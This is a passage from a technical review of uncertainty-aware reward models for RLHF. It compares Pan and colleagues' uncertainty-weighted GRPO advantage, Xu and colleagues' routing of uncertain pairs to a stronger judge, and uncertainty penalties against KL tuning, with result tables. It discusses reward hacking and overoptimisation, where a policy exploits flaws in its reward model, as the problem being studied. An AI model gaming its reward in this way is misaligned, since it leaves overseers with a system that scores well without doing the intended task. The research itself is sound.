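If the noise variance equals the variance of the true rewards, the estimate is halfway from μ to the score rᵢ. If the noise variance is three times as large, the estimate is a quarter of the way. The new advantage is w(rᵢ − μ) divided by S.

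When every response is equally noisy, this multiplies each ordinary GRPO advantage by S/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed scores. Pan and colleagues write that it reduces to ordinary GRPO in this case, but if noise makes up three-quarters of the group's variance, the factor is one half. The difference is useful because it reduces the influence of groups like the one with scores near 5, which ordinary GRPO magnifies.

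Their experiments measure how well the reward model predicts ratings on the half of the test data where it is most confident. The figures are R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain:

| Dataset | Random half, ordinary model | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
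| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The gains over the best competitor are small but consistent. However, each method is tested on the half of the responses it is most confident about, so the test responses differ between methods, and R² depends partly on how much the ratings in that half vary.

The abstract also claims less reward hacking and better alignment than standard GRPO. But Pan and colleagues report no GRPO training to support this, and their limitations section leaves evaluating online training to future work. Their results show that the uncertainty estimate can identify responses with accurate scores, but not whether the new advantage improves a policy.

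### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Penalising or filtering out uncertain responses loses the information in them. Xu and colleagues instead get a better judgement during training. For each prompt, the policy writes four responses, and the reward model predicts the difference in reward for every pair. If a pair's uncertainty is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead.

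The gaps go into REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others. With K responses, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ), summed over the other responses

This formula uses only differences, so the arbitrary constants cancel. The method turns a verdict from DeepSeek-R1 into a gap by treating the winner as almost certainly better, and it counts a tie as zero. At 99 percent certainty, for example, the gap would be 4.6 points. A slight preference therefore has the same effect as a strong one, and a few verdicts could outweigh the reward model's own, smaller gaps.

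Sending DeepSeek-R1 the most uncertain pairs improved accuracy more than sending it the same number at random, but uncertain pairs take it longer to judge. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24 percent took 540 seconds and gave an accuracy of 90.6 percent, while sending a random 24 percent took 361 seconds and gave 88.2 percent. In 541 seconds, DeepSeek-R1 could judge a random 42.5 percent, which gave 89.1 percent. Choosing by uncertainty was therefore 2.4 points more accurate than choosing at random for the same number of calls, and 1.5 points more accurate for the same time. Sending every pair took 1,113 seconds and gave 92.3 percent.

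The benefit to the trained policy is less certain. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 prompts and tested it on three sets of open-ended instructions:

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| None | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| 6.6%, uncertain | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
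| 6.4%, random | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| 18.3%, uncertain | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty did better than choosing them at random in most of these comparisons. However, sending a random 6.4 percent of pairs to a much better judge lowered the Arena-Hard win rate by 1.6 points, which is hard to explain except by chance. The largest gain from uncertain pairs on that test was 1.7 points, so it could also be due to chance. That run used 21,363 calls to DeepSeek-R1, about one per prompt.

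With routing, a competent judge can tell good unfamiliar responses from bad ones, whereas a penalty discourages both. The tests don't measure this advantage. Xu and colleagues also suggest adding the judge's verdicts to the reward model's training data, which would reduce its uncertainty about the policy's current responses.

### Is any of this better than tuning the KL penalty?

In Gao and colleagues' PPO experiments, a stronger KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. To beat a well-tuned KL penalty, an uncertainty method would have to give higher quality at the same KL distance from the initial policy, or let the policy move further before quality falls.

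On Reddit summaries, Zhai and colleagues' method reached higher gold scores than standard PPO at a lower KL divergence. But their method averaged scores from an ensemble, while standard PPO used a single reward model, so the averaging could explain part of the gain. Banerjee and Gopalan compared their own method with standard PPO at the same final KL divergence, and their method had the lower average score.

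The AdvPO experiments can't settle whether penalising uncertain responses improves PPO. In the test with a gold model, Zhang, Ton and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0 to provoke severe overoptimisation. AdvPO kept the policy at a small KL divergence with a high gold score, but plain PPO with a suitable KL penalty might have done the same. In the test with human comparisons, AdvPO and PPO both used a KL coefficient of 0.05. Sun and colleagues varied the weight of PURM's uncertainty penalty but not the KL coefficient.

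The study by Coste and colleagues is still the best evidence for combining an uncertainty penalty with a KL penalty. In it, a conservative ensemble needed a much smaller KL penalty than a single reward model and reached a higher gold score. However, the study's labels contained random noise, which favours ensembles.

A fair test would train policies on the mean score of the same ensemble, with and without the uncertainty penalty, trying a range of KL coefficients for each and choosing checkpoints by the same rule. People, or a model trained on different data, would then compare the best policy trained with the penalty to the best one trained without it.
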